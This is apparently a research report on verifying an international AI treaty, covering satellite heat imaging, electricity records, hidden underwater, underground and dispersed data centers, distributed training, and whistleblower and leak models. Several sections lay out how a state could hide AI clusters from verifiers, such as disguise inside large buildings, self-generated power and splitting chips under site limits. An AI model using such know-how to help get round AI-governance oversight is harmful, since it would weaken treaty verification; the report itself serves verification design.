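Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, which thermal satellites can measure. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal image, with 3.5-meter pixels, of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). SatVu said the image shows which cooling systems and substations are under load (*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*). A second satellite followed in March 2026, and such images are now for sale through UP42, including one of a data center in Abilene (UP42, *SatVu*).

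At this resolution, a building of 2,000 square meters, enough for about 10,000 H100s, would cover some 160 pixels. A thermal image could help a verifier tell a working data center from an idle one, or spot a supposed warehouse that gives off far too much heat. But a bitcoin mine releases as much heat as an AI cluster that draws the same power, and a small factory might too. SatVu also chose sites that were already known, so its images are weak evidence that heat could reveal an unknown one.

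Drones and airplanes can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimeters across, but the images show only its exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider sensors that pick up noise or ground vibrations from fans and compressors. These might detect machinery underground, where cameras can't reach. Because someone has to place them near the site, they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

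### A test that missed four small sites

The claim that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts depends on one classifier, a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

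The perfect score is weak evidence if the sample contained only a few large sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many it contained. A program that misses a quarter of large data centers would still find every one in a sample of ten about 6 percent of the time, but it would find every one in a sample of 50 less than once in a million times.

The four misses are even weaker evidence, because a classifier that could find 40 percent of small data centers would still miss four in a row about 13 percent of the time. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might begin to fail anywhere in that range. And every data center in the sample was already known to be one, which makes the test a poor guide to sites that a state is hiding.

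Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. In their view, it shows that a verifier could detect a 10-megawatt site but does not establish the smallest size that a verifier could find. More effort or classified methods might reveal smaller sites.

### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten's better argument for their threshold is based on cooling equipment. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller sites use equipment that many ordinary buildings also have. The table gives their assessment for four sizes of facility, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the facility. The building statistics are from a 2018 survey by the US Energy Information Administration.

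| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Few on this scale | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of those above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers in 3%, with 19% of floor space | Much harder |
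| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | Packaged units on 43%, with 58% of floor space | No |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, which would look odd with a row of tall cooling towers beside it. The chillers for a cluster of 1,000 could belong to a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The draft treaty's limit is far lower, at 16 H100s.

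The power figures assume H100s, and other chips would change the sizes somewhat. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 8.5 megawatts, while at Horinger's they would need about 21. A hidden cluster of Huawei's Ascends would therefore be easier to detect than one of NVIDIA's newer chips with the same computing power.

The building statistics also suggest that a state could easily disguise its 10,000 chips by putting them in a corner of a very large building. Almost half of such buildings have cooling towers, so the towers would no longer look odd. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) likewise judges that a state could hide a data center more easily in an ordinary industrial building than underwater or underground.

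Because of such disguises, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They have no test of deliberate concealment that would support a firmer answer at either size.

### False alarms among a million buildings

A search method must also avoid flagging too many buildings without hidden clusters. Suppose a country has a million buildings that could hold a hidden cluster, and five of them do. The table shows results for a verifier's program that finds all five.

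| False-positive rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Chance that a flagged building is a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 33% |

A program that wrongly flags 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings would leave the verifier with 10,000 suspect sites. Inspectors who visited ten a day would need almost three years to see them all. A false alarm rate of 0.01 percent would leave only 100, a manageable number if the state allows inspections. But to show with 95 percent confidence that a program's rate is this low, researchers would have to run it on about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a single false alarm.

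Searching for cooling towers alone would not narrow the candidates nearly enough. If 3 percent of smaller buildings have one, a million such buildings include 30,000 with a tower. An analyst could rule out many of these by the type and size of the equipment, but probably not the 29,900 needed to get down to 100.

Even a classifier that identified data centers perfectly would flag some that have no AI chips, so somebody would have to find out what was inside each one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

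Combining satellite images with electricity records can shorten the list of suspected sites. If each wrongly flags 1 percent of buildings, and their errors are independent, only 0.01 percent of buildings, or 100 in a million, will be wrongly flagged by both. Koopmanschap and Barten assume independence, which is probably too optimistic, because chemical plants and large hospitals also have big cooling systems and use power around the clock. If a tenth of the buildings wrongly flagged in images also use electricity like a data center, 1,000 in a million will remain on the list instead of 100. Requiring both signs would also miss more hidden data centers. If each method finds 90 percent of them, only about 81 percent will be flagged by both.

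Once the verifier has cleared a building, it needs to look again only if the building changes, and satellites are best at showing new construction and equipment. Most of the false alarms would therefore come in the first search.

### Electricity records and who holds them

A state can't hide a data center's electricity use by disguising the building. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night, whereas a data center's use is high and nearly constant. A utility could search its records for customers with this pattern, including those in buildings that look ordinary from above.

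Many other customers' electricity use resembles a data center's. At 10 megawatts, Koopmanschap and Barten list metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and universities. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. At 1 megawatt, the list also includes supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kilowatts, a hidden cluster would be one of millions of similar customers. Even a 10-megawatt data center would be too small to notice in national totals, since 10 megawatts is less than 0.1 percent of New York City's peak demand alone.

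Utility records are most useful to a government searching its own territory for hidden, privately owned data centers. The government can order the utility to hand over the records and compare each customer's electricity use with its stated business. A foreign verifier has to get the same data from the utility or from the state it suspects. If that state controls the utility, it can remove a customer from the files or add the hidden cluster's power to a smelter's bill. To check the records, inspectors would need their own meters on power lines and substations, and would have to know which lines to watch.

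A state can also avoid the grid by generating its own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively easy at any scale. They add that American policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make this look normal. But generators also leave traces. Gas turbines need fuel and have exhaust stacks, and people in an airplane could count the turbines at Colossus. The power station can be some distance from the chips, as at Colossus 2, where xAI put its turbines across the state line in Mississippi. An industrial site that already generates its own electricity might be able to spare 10 megawatts without adding a turbine, and no utility would have a record of that power use.

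## Engineering studies of concealed and dispersed data centers

A data center that can't be recognized in satellite images would still need power, cooling, a network and people to repair it. Researchers have most closely studied whether a state could provide these on the seabed. They have also written a good deal about splitting one training run among many small sites, but much less about underground sites.

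### A cluster on the seabed

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser ask whether a state could train a frontier model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Servers and network switches would raise the total to about 150, and denser hardware might need 200. Koopmanschap and Barten assume only about 100 megawatts for the same number of chips.

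Nobody has built anything close to the underwater data center that Teague and colleagues describe. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, which is more power per capsule than anyone has verifiably run underwater. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and had no GPUs. The Chinese company Highlander operates the only commercial underwater data centers, including two capsules off Hainan with about 400 servers each. Its newer Shanghai site was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, though it is not completely submerged.

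Power and cooling would not prevent such a project. Submarine cables routinely carry gigawatts, and in Natick's first small trial, cooling took 3 percent of the total power. The network would be harder to build, since a cluster of this size needs hundreds of switches and very dense cabling, but Teague and colleagues think a determined state could pay for it.

### Maintenance without access

The main obstacle is maintenance. Technicians in a large cluster regularly reseat the transceivers that connect optical cables, clean the fibers and replace failed parts. In today's underwater designs, nobody can do this until a ship raises the whole capsule.

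Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, training on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

Most of Meta's interruptions came from faults in GPUs or their memory, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. An underwater site might have fewer of these faults. Less than 1 percent of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people to disturb the equipment. But Natick's servers did much less demanding work, and Teague and colleagues note that nitrogen would not prevent failures in the optical links.

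A state could install spare hardware instead of making repairs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses Meta's record to derive a rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would have about 4,300 failures. If each failure permanently disabled one chip, the cluster would lose about 4 percent of its capacity. If each disabled an eight-chip server, it would lose nearly 30 percent. The real loss could be smaller, because some interruptions need no repair.

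Newer software also tolerates failures better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which groups of chips train independently, so one group's failure does not stop the rest. Its models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, and the system kept working through continuous hardware failures. Maintenance may therefore be a smaller obstacle than Teague and colleagues suggest, though they accept that a state could overcome it at great cost and with long delays.

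### Heat, sound and ships

A working underwater data center would be hard to detect by its heat. Current commercial capsules sit about 35 meters down. Teague and colleagues calculate that, in most open coastal water, heat released at that depth would be diluted so much that it would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Satellites have followed warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that 5,900-megawatt plant releases its water at a single point on the surface. Thermal images would help mainly in very shallow or calm water. SatVu's sharper images would not solve the problem, because its newer satellite doesn't cover the wavelengths needed to measure absolute sea temperature.

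Underwater microphones are slightly more likely to detect the site. Electrical transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone could detect the site from 5 to 20 kilometers away. This range is rough because their estimate of the site's loudness could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction. A state's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometers from its coast, so the verifier would probably have to place microphones inside it.

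The hum would not identify the source either, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. An underwater drone with sonar could show what was there, but Teague and colleagues think such surveys are so intrusive that an agreement would have to allow them explicitly.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they get almost no signal from submerged objects. They are much more useful during construction, the most visible phase. The capsules are pressure vessels, which require skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build such submarines. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a large site needs. These ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar can help find a ship whose transponder is switched off. Ordinary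 satellite images can also show unusual activity at shipyards.

This surveillance would miss a cable that a state laid before the agreement or disguised as commercial work. Teague and colleagues expect repair ships to reveal the site later, but a state that relied on spare hardware would need fewer repair visits, so detection is not guaranteed. These findings come from calculations and existing small sites, since nobody has tested whether a verifier could find a hidden underwater cluster.

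### Underground and disguised sites

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide a data center on land than on the seabed. Technicians can reach chips in a mine, and the state can present the construction as mining or civil engineering. An ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Either might be easier to detect than a seabed site once running, but Teague and colleagues think the easier construction probably makes up for that. They offer this as a judgment and cite no study of either kind of site.

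Some data centers already operate underground. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, describes one that the American company Iron Mountain runs in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania, and a Second World War bunker in Gothenburg that the Swedish company Bahnhof is converting into another. The owners advertise these sites, so they do not show that a state could keep one secret. The large tunnels that states have dug for military use are weaker evidence, because a command post or a weapons store gives off far less heat than an AI cluster.

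Putting a cluster underground hides the building, but 100,000 H100s would still need at least 100 megawatts of power and a way to release the heat. Scher and colleagues compare the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city's. They point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines for aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. An operating mine might already have a large enough power connection for a site with 10,000 chips.

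New excavation would leave traces too. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 2,000 square meters per 10,000 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about 20,000 square meters. Digging a cavern of that area, 5 meters high, would produce 100,000 cubic meters of rock, or roughly 270,000 tonnes. A state could avoid most of the digging by reusing a mine, but inspectors could list known mines and check them.

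Ground sensors might detect the machinery, but Koopmanschap and Barten found them in only one of the eight proposals they compared. They do not estimate the smallest site such sensors could detect, because a state can suppress the signals. Land sites are therefore plausibly the more likely choice, but much less engineering work supports this claim than supports the case against the seabed.

### Why chips exchange data during training

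A state could divide its chips among many small sites instead of hiding one large one. How well this works depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

During training, several copies of a model process different batches of data. Each copy calculates small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. *Agora* explains that the copies then share these changes, called gradients, and all apply the same update so their weights stay the same. This can happen several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips holding different parts of a copy also have to exchange data.

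Links inside a modern data center carry 400 gigabits per second or more, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with the usual method. Each update would require sending and receiving 32 bits for each of the model's 671 billion weights, which would take about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 updates, so it would take about 5,000 years.

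Newer methods greatly reduce this traffic. With DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress their updates by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. The 500-fold reduction alone would shorten the 5,000 years to ten, and a further hundredfold compression would cut it to about five weeks. These times are simple calculations, and Epoch AI warns that developers have not tested many of these methods on a large scale or in combination.

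### How large dispersed training runs have become

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that pool chips over the internet. Companies already link data centers to train frontier models. Scher and Thiergart quote Google's account of training Gemini Ultra in several data centers, with chips across them updating together over the company's own network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

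Training runs over the internet are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (2026) presents a model with 72 billion weights and describes its training as the largest run so far on globally distributed computers. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, puts the run at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and, as of May 2026, still considered it the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. That is about half the computation the draft treaty allows and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The model's quality matches that of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

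Epoch AI found that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because it expects the networks running them to have trouble gathering enough chips.

The small size of today's training runs over the internet is weak evidence that a state could not train a much larger model across several secret sites. A state with a large hidden stock would already have the chips, and it could connect a few medium-sized sites with private fiber, a setup closer to Google's than to a volunteer network.

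### The cost of spreading chips out

Spreading training across sites wastes some computation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. At that rate, eight sites with 1,250 H100s each would do the work of about 6,700 H100s in one place. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data center.

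Rahman estimated the cost for a developer who keeps every site within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, uses ordinary internet connections, and trains for up to two years. The table's last column shows the size of an efficient training run in one data center that would produce an equally good model.

| Size of run | Rule that applies above this size | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
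|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations under the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting in California | about 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first row is a serious problem for the draft treaty because many companies, as well as states, could afford $1.6 million. The largest run would lose almost four-fifths of its computation. Its cost is also the least certain, because the experiments behind the model used at most 16 copies and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest run.

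A state willing to risk larger sites would lose less efficiency. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites and suppose, purely for illustration, that this adds 30 percent to the cost. They argue that a state determined to cheat could easily afford the increase.

Running a finished model is much easier to disperse than training one. If each site has enough memory for a full copy, the copies can process requests separately without exchanging gradients. A state that had stolen a model could therefore divide its chips among sites with little loss.

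### More sites, but the same missing chips

Satellites are less useful against dispersed chips because each site can be too small to stand out. But every site needs a building, power, deliveries and repairs. If a verifier had a 2 percent chance of finding any given site within a year, independent of the others, it would have a 33 percent chance of finding at least one of 20 sites and an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of 100. Whether dispersal helps the state therefore depends on how much harder each small site is to find than one large one.

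Rahman expects that inspectors who reached one site could find evidence of the others. They might still struggle to prove that a small cluster was part of a larger training run. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo would let the remaining sites continue training, so he recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. More sites also require more staff, any of whom might report the project.

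Rahman rates monitoring of network traffic as very ineffective against both states and private developers. Most traffic is encrypted, and he calculates that a small site could take part in a run above 10²⁵ FLOP with less traffic than an average American home connection can carry. Private fiber between larger sites might leave construction or leasing records, but a state could control those records.

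Restricting the network connections of declared chips could be more useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently exchange gradients with another site. This would help prevent a state from adding declared chips to a secret training run, though it would not affect chips that inspectors have not found.

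Chip tracking still works when chips are dispersed, because 10,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the registry whether they are in one building or a hundred. Dispersal may widen the gap, since a dispersed training run needs more chips to produce an equally good model in the same time. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states.

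Rahman also wants to limit memory at unregistered sites. He reads the draft treaty's 16-chip limit as covering only computing speed, so a site could have many slower chips with a lot of memory. If each site were limited to 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, a developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The limit would also make a 10²⁵ FLOP training run about 50 percent more expensive.

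A state could still use old chips missing from the first inventory to push a training run above the limit, because dispersed training can combine different types of chips. Many chips already in use cannot support location checks, and Rahman expects this gap to last until those chips wear out.

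## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Even if a state hides its chips from satellites, some people have to know where they are. Baker and colleagues base three of their six verification layers on these people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. They need little new technology, so states could start using them quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

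### Who would know about an eleventh data center

In the earlier example, a state declares ten data centers and secretly runs an eleventh. A whistleblower, such as an electrician who worked at the eleventh, could tell the verifier about it. Someone being interviewed might reveal it by accident. If two purchasing officers disagree about where a shipment of cooling equipment went, for example, the verifier has a reason to trace it. Intelligence agencies can work without the state's cooperation. They might recruit someone at the site (human intelligence), intercept its communications (signals intelligence) or break into a supplier's computers (cyber intelligence).

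Many kinds of people could reveal a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues list the researchers who use it, the officials who ordered it, and the staff who design, build, maintain and guard it. Suppliers of chips, electricity and other equipment may also know about it, as may people in finance, procurement and legal departments. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds local residents who notice something suspicious.

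To show how many people a large AI project involves, Baker and colleagues counted the names developers listed in their papers on three well-known models or model families.

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who helped with the computing infrastructure. All three lists probably omit suppliers' employees and the people who built and maintained the data centers. These people may be the most useful for finding an undeclared site, because they know where it is. But a secret project would have a reason to keep its team small, which the three companies did not, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

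### How the whistleblower program would work

An employee may know about a data center without knowing that the government left it off the declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. The state would load these parts onto a computer in a jointly guarded room. A representative from each side would watch the employee but could not see the screen. The verifier would take only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the files, to confirm that the employee saw the same declaration as the verifier.

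Employees also need a safe way to report what they know. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose office has hidden cameras or whose computer the state has tampered with. Under the program, the state would have to send relevant employees to regular meetings in a building that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give a whistleblower away. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, which is too many to send, so the verifier would concentrate on the most relevant ones.

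The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but could not hand over models, data or code. The state could ask its employees afterward whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets.

Training, professional norms, money and offers of asylum could encourage people to report violations. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent for financial rewards. It awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023, and it pays them 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their tips help to bring in. But the commission's whistleblowers report companies to a government that can protect them, while an employee who reported a treaty violation would be reporting their own government.

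Another weakness of the program is that the state decides whom to send. A list of employees can be incomplete, just as a list of chips can. Baker and colleagues suggest checking it against publications and social media, testing whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and asking whether the number of employees is normal for the work. Any impostor the state sends could also reveal the deception. But if a hidden data center belongs to a military unit that appears on no staff list, its technicians will never visit the verifier's office.

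Tracking specialists might help a verifier detect covert projects. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and left their employers, a verifier could ask where they had gone, though it would be much less likely to notice the absence of less prominent workers, such as electricians. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could identify most leading researchers in hardware security, whom a state might need to defeat the locks on its chips. One academic they interviewed put the number in the United States at 100 to 200. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, only two would monitor where AI researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists the detection of covert projects as a separate group among its 28 verification mechanisms, but ranks the mechanisms only by an informal judgment of costs and benefits.

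### How many interviews it takes

Interviewing many employees matters because most know nothing about a hidden site. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 employees know about one, and that each has a 10 percent chance of letting something slip when questioned. Twenty random interviews would give the verifier about a 10 percent chance of learning something, and 200 would give it about 64 percent. More interviews would also produce more false leads, because honest people misremember. If 2 percent of the employees who don't know about the site contradicted the records by mistake, 200 interviews would produce about four false leads.

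All these figures are invented, and the chance of a slip depends on how well people can lie. Baker and colleagues mention that reliable lie detectors would make interviews much stronger, but they don't recommend developing any, because governments could abuse them.

### A simple model of leaks

If *n* people know a secret, and each has the same independent chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, then

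chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking within a year, a project of 500 people has a 92 percent chance of a leak in that time, and a project of 50 has a 22 percent chance. The 0.5 percent is invented, however, and the result depends heavily on it.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from three American secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out, and calculated *p* from that. In the FBI's forensic service, which had about 500 people, a scientist revealed unsound methods after six years, giving a *p* of 0.0245 percent a year. For PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden disclosed, Grimes used 30,000 people and six years and got about 0.0004 percent. The Tuskegee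 study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, gave almost the same figure. The table applies his estimates to the leak model.

| People who know | Invented *p* (0.5%) | Highest estimate (0.0245%) | Lowest estimate (0.0004%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 92% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 71% | 2% |

The invented figure is 20 times the highest estimate, so 92 percent looks far too optimistic. At the highest estimate, a group of 500 would have only a 3 percent chance of leaking during a 90-day training run, though construction would give them longer to talk.

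Grimes deliberately chose numbers that make secrets look easy to keep. He counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 people knew, *p* would be 30 times higher and a group of 500 would have a 6 percent chance of leaking each year. *Correction* (2016) fixes an error in his equations that affects only groups whose size changes over time.

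Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's work does not show that large secrets usually come out. Hagen draws partly on the philosopher David Coady, who points out that nobody can list the secrets that were kept, so nobody knows what share of all secrets has been exposed. Estimates of *p* based only on exposed cases will tend to be too high. Many secrets also need to last only until the plan has worked. A state would succeed if it finished training its model before anyone talked.

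Estimates of *p* from public cases can also be too low for a verifier's purposes, because people who pass secrets to foreign intelligence agencies usually want nobody to find out. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, warns that the most capable insiders may never be discovered, so organizations underestimate how many such threats they have. Also, none of Grimes's whistleblowers had regular meetings with foreign inspectors or an offer of asylum. A treaty might raise *p* well above his estimates, but there is no data on how much.

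### Why leaks are not independent

The leak model also treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's, an assumption Grimes makes explicit in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But in a secret state project, the same recruiters choose everyone and the same security service watches them. If the vetting is good, nearly all the staff will be loyal, and if the state publicly punishes one whistleblower, it frightens the rest. Vetting can cover very large groups. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked everyone's background.

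Suppose, in the same example, that the verifier doesn't know how good the state's security is. There is a 50 percent chance that it is excellent and *p* is 0.01 percent, and a 50 percent chance that it is poor and *p* is 0.99 percent. The average is still 0.5 percent. But a project of 500 people now has a 5 percent chance of leaking in the first case and a 99 percent chance in the second. The overall chance is 52 percent, compared with 92 percent in the simple model. For a project of 50, the chance falls only from 22 to 20 percent. The simple model is therefore most misleading for large projects, where its high estimates would most reassure the verifier.

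Secrecy also depends on how much each person knows. Hagen cites a former Pentagon liaison to the CIA who described how planners divided information so that no single leak would do much damage. A builder might believe that a hidden site is a bank's data center. Such people shouldn't count toward *n* unless they can find out that the building is missing from the declaration.

### Repression and false reports

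A government can watch its employees, threaten them and punish their families. Equal-length visits to the verifier would help hide which employee had talked, but only if many people knew the secret. If 200 employees visit in a month and inspectors then go straight to a site that only three of them knew about, the state can narrow its suspects to those three. Asylum might protect the whistleblower but not relatives who stayed behind. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state might defeat their program if it divided up information carefully enough and chose loyal people.

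The threat of leaks makes cheating harder because a state that relies on a few trusted people gives up much of the workforce it could otherwise use. Scher and colleagues expect the possibility of whistleblowing to deter violations even if nobody comes forward.

Financial rewards could encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently. A state could also plant false reports to waste inspectors' time or to get inspectors into a rival's military base. Even genuine reports may not convince anyone. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that never settled the matter, partly because so many other confessions were dubious.

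A tip about a data center is easier to check than most confessions, because inspectors only need to see whether the building contains AI chips. Checking 20 tips a year, even if 19 were false, would be far less work than checking 10,000 buildings flagged by a satellite search. But the tip would have to include a location, and the state would have to let inspectors in before it could move the chips.

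### When AI systems replace the staff

Baker and colleagues accept that automation could weaken all three human layers, because fewer people will know what a cluster is for if AI systems do the engineering. They reply that some people would remain, such as the project's leaders and the staff who build and maintain the data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* describes hands-on maintenance, which supports this reply for now.

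Automation would still reduce the chance of a leak. Suppose a project employs 300 researchers and engineers and 200 people who build, supply and maintain the site. If AI systems replaced 90 percent of the first group, 230 people would remain. At the invented *p* of 0.5 percent, the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 92 to 68 percent. At Grimes's highest estimate of *p*, it would fall from 12 to 5 percent. The real decline could be larger, because the people replaced would be those who best understood the project.

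Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this training or never provide it, but somebody would have to do that work and could become a whistleblower. The rule protects against a state that adapts an existing compliant model. It would do little once a state had AI engineers without the training and no longer needed many people.

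### Whistleblower laws for AI workers

American AI workers still have patchy protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. If a treaty banned undeclared clusters and national law also made them illegal, those laws would cover reports of them.

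Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies.

| Place | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for employees and contractors of AI companies | Before Congress |
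| California | Whistleblower protections in the state's AI safety law | Enacted, with narrowed coverage |
| New York | Attorney general's confidential portal for AI workers | Open |
| New York | RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose safety measures and report incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. He introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Late amendments to California's law reduced the number of people it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). New York's attorney general is asking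 workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct, and Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* predicts more complaints as a result.

These measures might help the American government find a company's undeclared chips, but they offer little protection to someone who reports a foreign state project, because American law can't stop another government from imprisoning that person. The federal bill is about AI companies, so it would not clearly cover a secret US government laboratory either. A treaty would need its own rule protecting people who speak to foreign inspectors, and each government would have to honor that rule even when its own secrets were at stake. Wasil and colleagues recommend international cooperation on whistleblower protection, which would at least help people who manage to leave the country.

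### What intelligence agencies can find and share

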